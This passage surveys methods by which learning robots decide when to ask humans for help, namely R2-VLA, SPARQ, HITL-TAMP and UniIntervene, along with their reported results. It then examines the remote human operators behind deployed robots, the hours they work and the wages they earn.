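R2-VLA calibrates on whether the robot finishes the task, so it also accounts for clumsy movements. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict how far the robot's next movement will be from an expert's. The robot asks for help when the predicted distance exceeds a threshold.

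The program chooses the threshold by trying several candidates on complete practice runs. Suppose the owner will accept failure in at most 20% of tasks, and one candidate fails in 15 of 100 runs. This is weak evidence that the candidate is good enough, because one with a true failure rate of 20% would do this well about 13% of the time. For a second candidate that fails in 10 runs, that chance is 0.6%. If the program tests ten candidates and allows a 10% total chance of error, it requires a chance below 1% for each, so it would reject the first candidate and accept the second. It then uses the accepted candidate that asks for help least often.

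R2-VLA met its target success rate in 11 of 12 simulated settings, but it passed 14% to 66% of decisions to an expert. With the model π₀-FAST, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0% while the expert made 49% of the decisions. When the same share of decisions was passed on at random, success was 65.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing which decisions to pass on. On the longest tasks, the target was only 40%, so a robot could meet it while failing 60% of the time.

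The "expert" was another trained policy that could respond at any step. A person would find it exhausting to supply half of a robot's movements. R2-VLA does store each response as an example for similar situations later, and in the tests it queried the expert less often as these examples accumulated. After each update, however, Liu and colleagues had to recalibrate on new practice runs to keep the guarantee.

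### Asking when learning stalls

During training, a robot can also base its questions on whether it is still improving. SPARQ, from Muraleedharan and J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, requests help if performance falls by more than a set amount or doesn't improve for a set number of steps. After each request, it has to wait before making another. It also has a fixed total budget B:

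Σₜ qₜ ≤ B

Here qₜ is 1 if the robot asks at step t and 0 if it doesn't. The reward at each step is the environment reward plus a weighted feedback score, minus a small penalty if the robot asked.

Muraleedharan and J H tested SPARQ on a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program in place of the person.

| When the robot asks | Success | Questions per success | Return after the cost of questions |
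|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0 | 91.1 |
| At every step | 100% | 1.33 | 198.4 |
| At random | 100% | 0.63 | 196.6 |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 0.66 | 192.4 |

SPARQ needed half as many questions as asking at every step, but asking at random worked just as well. Muraleedharan and J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task, where help is useful at almost any moment. They report that SPARQ learned more steadily and spread its questions more evenly, which might be easier on a person. Their penalty of 0.05 per question understates the demand on a person's time and is too small to matter beside returns of nearly 200, so asking at every step scored highest.

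SPARQ needs a measure of progress, such as the distance to the cube. If the table-clearing robot measured progress by counting the items it removed, its score would keep rising as it took every half-full cup. Learning would never appear to stall, so the robot would never ask a person.

### Handing over the difficult steps

A planner can hand a person the steps that someone has already identified as difficult. *Human-In-The-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (Mandlekar, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) describes HITL-TAMP, a system that collects demonstrations this way. The planner moves the arm and carries objects, while a person performs the parts that require precise contact, such as inserting a frame into a stand.

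The planner learns where to stop and hand over control from about three demonstrations of each difficult step. The program runs each demonstration backwards from success to the last moment when the two objects were a set distance apart, then records their relative position and the robot's grip. In later attempts, the planner brings the object to one of these positions and gives a person control through a smartphone. When it detects that the object is attached, it takes control back and makes a new plan.

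While the operator helps one robot, others can work under the planner's control. A robot that reaches a difficult step joins a queue, and the operator helps one robot at a time. If each robot works alone for 40 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of help, one operator can keep at most (40 + 10) ÷ 10 = 5 robots busy, and a sixth would only add waiting time.

In a study, 15 people used each system for ten minutes per task. The table shows the average number of demonstrations per person and how well a policy trained on one person's demonstrations performed.

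| Task | Demonstrations: ordinary teleoperation | Demonstrations: HITL-TAMP | Policy success: ordinary | Policy success: HITL-TAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | 11.2 | 28.7 | 24.4% | 90.7% |
| Fit a square part | 11.1 | 49.8 | 1.2% | 80.0% |
| Assemble three pieces | 7.8 | 15.1 | 0.0% | 27.7% |

With HITL-TAMP, the planner still does the easy parts after training and the policy replaces only the human operator, so the policies' success rates don't come only from the larger number of demonstrations. Novices also gained little on the hardest task, with 8.0 demonstrations instead of 7.0.

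HITL-TAMP requests help at every step its designers assigned to a person, even if the robot could already do that step, and at no others. Because it doesn't detect uncertainty and carrying is assigned to the planner, it would carry away a half-full cup without requesting help.

### Leaving rescues to a model

Takeover methods such as HIL-SERL need someone to notice trouble and then steer the robot out of it. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, train a model to do both. It estimates the robot's progress V on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates a risk from how far recent gains have fallen short of an expected gain ε:

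risk = (1 − V) × Σᵢ γⁱ(ε − ΔVₜ₋ᵢ)

ΔVₜ₋ᵢ is the change in estimated progress i steps ago, and γ gives older steps less weight. Suppose the robot should gain 0.02 per step but has gained nothing for three steps, and γ is 0.9. The weighted shortfalls add up to 0.02 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.054. The risk is then 0.038 at V = 0.3 but 0.005 at V = 0.9. The same pause therefore counts as less risky near the end of the task, when the robot may be making a final adjustment before a memory module clicks into place.

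When the risk is too high, the program searches past takeovers for a similar situation and retrieves a better position that the robot reached afterwards. A separate policy then moves the robot towards it.

On five tasks with a physical arm, people controlled 14.6% of training steps with UniIntervene and 34.3% with HIL-SERL, a reduction of 57%. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, a relative gain of 8.6%, but with 20 test attempts per task, this could be due to chance. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that rescues are less reliable for failures missing from the stored human takeovers, so some of the reduction in human control depends on earlier human work.

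The successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026), removes most of the remaining steering. A scheduler chooses among three controllers: the learning policy, a program that steers the arm back to a successful demonstration, and a task-specific program called CodePolicy that uses ready-made movements. The scheduler learns the value of each choice while the policy is learning, with a penalty for using either helper program. Because a good helper could prevent the policy from ever practising, the system regularly tests the policy alone, and it lengthens these tests when the policy passes several in a row.

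| Method | Average success | Steps controlled by a person |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL, which recovers using one demonstration | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

On the longest task, moving a ring, training took 131 minutes and a person steered for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. Someone still had to be ready to stop the arm, and the 0.3% doesn't include time spent watching.

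The robot also needed far more help than the 0.77% figure implies, since automatic helpers and people together controlled 56% of training steps on average. As the policy improved at the ring task, its share of control rose from 36% to 91%. But success fell to zero on both tasks where Lin and colleagues tested the robot without CodePolicy. Some of the human work therefore moved from steering the robot to preparing a program for each task.

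Neither version would necessarily stop a robot from taking away a drink the owner still wants. A robot carrying a half-full cup steadily to the sink is making progress by its own estimate, so UniIntervene has no basis for stopping it. The successor could learn from a reward that includes the owner's judgment, but only after the robot had taken some cups by mistake.

### Operators and robots

Training still often takes one person per robot. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* describes Fernando Flores, a "senior robotic pilot" at the San Francisco company Encord, who can spend eight hours a day steering robot arms through the same task, pouring a cup of coffee. After each attempt, he checks for spills, empties the mug back into the pot by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. He says the repetition can cause discomfort.

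Many robots also depend on a human operator when they are not being trained. In the University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense says that most of the humanoids people see either are teleoperated or follow very specific routines.

About 60 people in Manila monitor shelf-stocking robots made by the Tokyo company Telexistence in more than 300 stores around the clock, according to Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*. When a robot drops a can, one of them puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to make the robot pick it up. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* reports that one operator supervises up to 50 robots and steps in about 50 times in an eight-hour shift, for up to five minutes each time.

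Fifty robots per operator is a maximum, and the typical number is probably lower. If the 60 people work in three equal shifts and each store has one robot, each operator on duty has about 15. Holistic News also reports that the robots work alone 96% of the time. If 50 robots ran for a full shift and needed help for the other 4%, they would need 16 hours of help, but 50 rescues of five minutes would take only about four hours. The figures could be consistent if the robots are idle for much of the shift, or if the 4% counts attempts rather than time.

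The saving in working hours may also be small. The Robot Report, a trade publication, estimates that each robot replaces one to three hours of human labour a day, or 300 to 900 hours for 300 robots. Sixty operators working eight hours each would work 480 hours. Towards the low end of the estimate, the operators could therefore work more hours in total than the shelf stockers they replace, though the comparison is rough because not everyone works every day and some stores may have more than one robot.

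The saving in wages is much clearer. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore* reports that the operators earn about $250 to $315 a month, while Holistic News puts Japan's average minimum wage at nearly $2,400. At those rates, the system could cut costs even if it saved no human labour.
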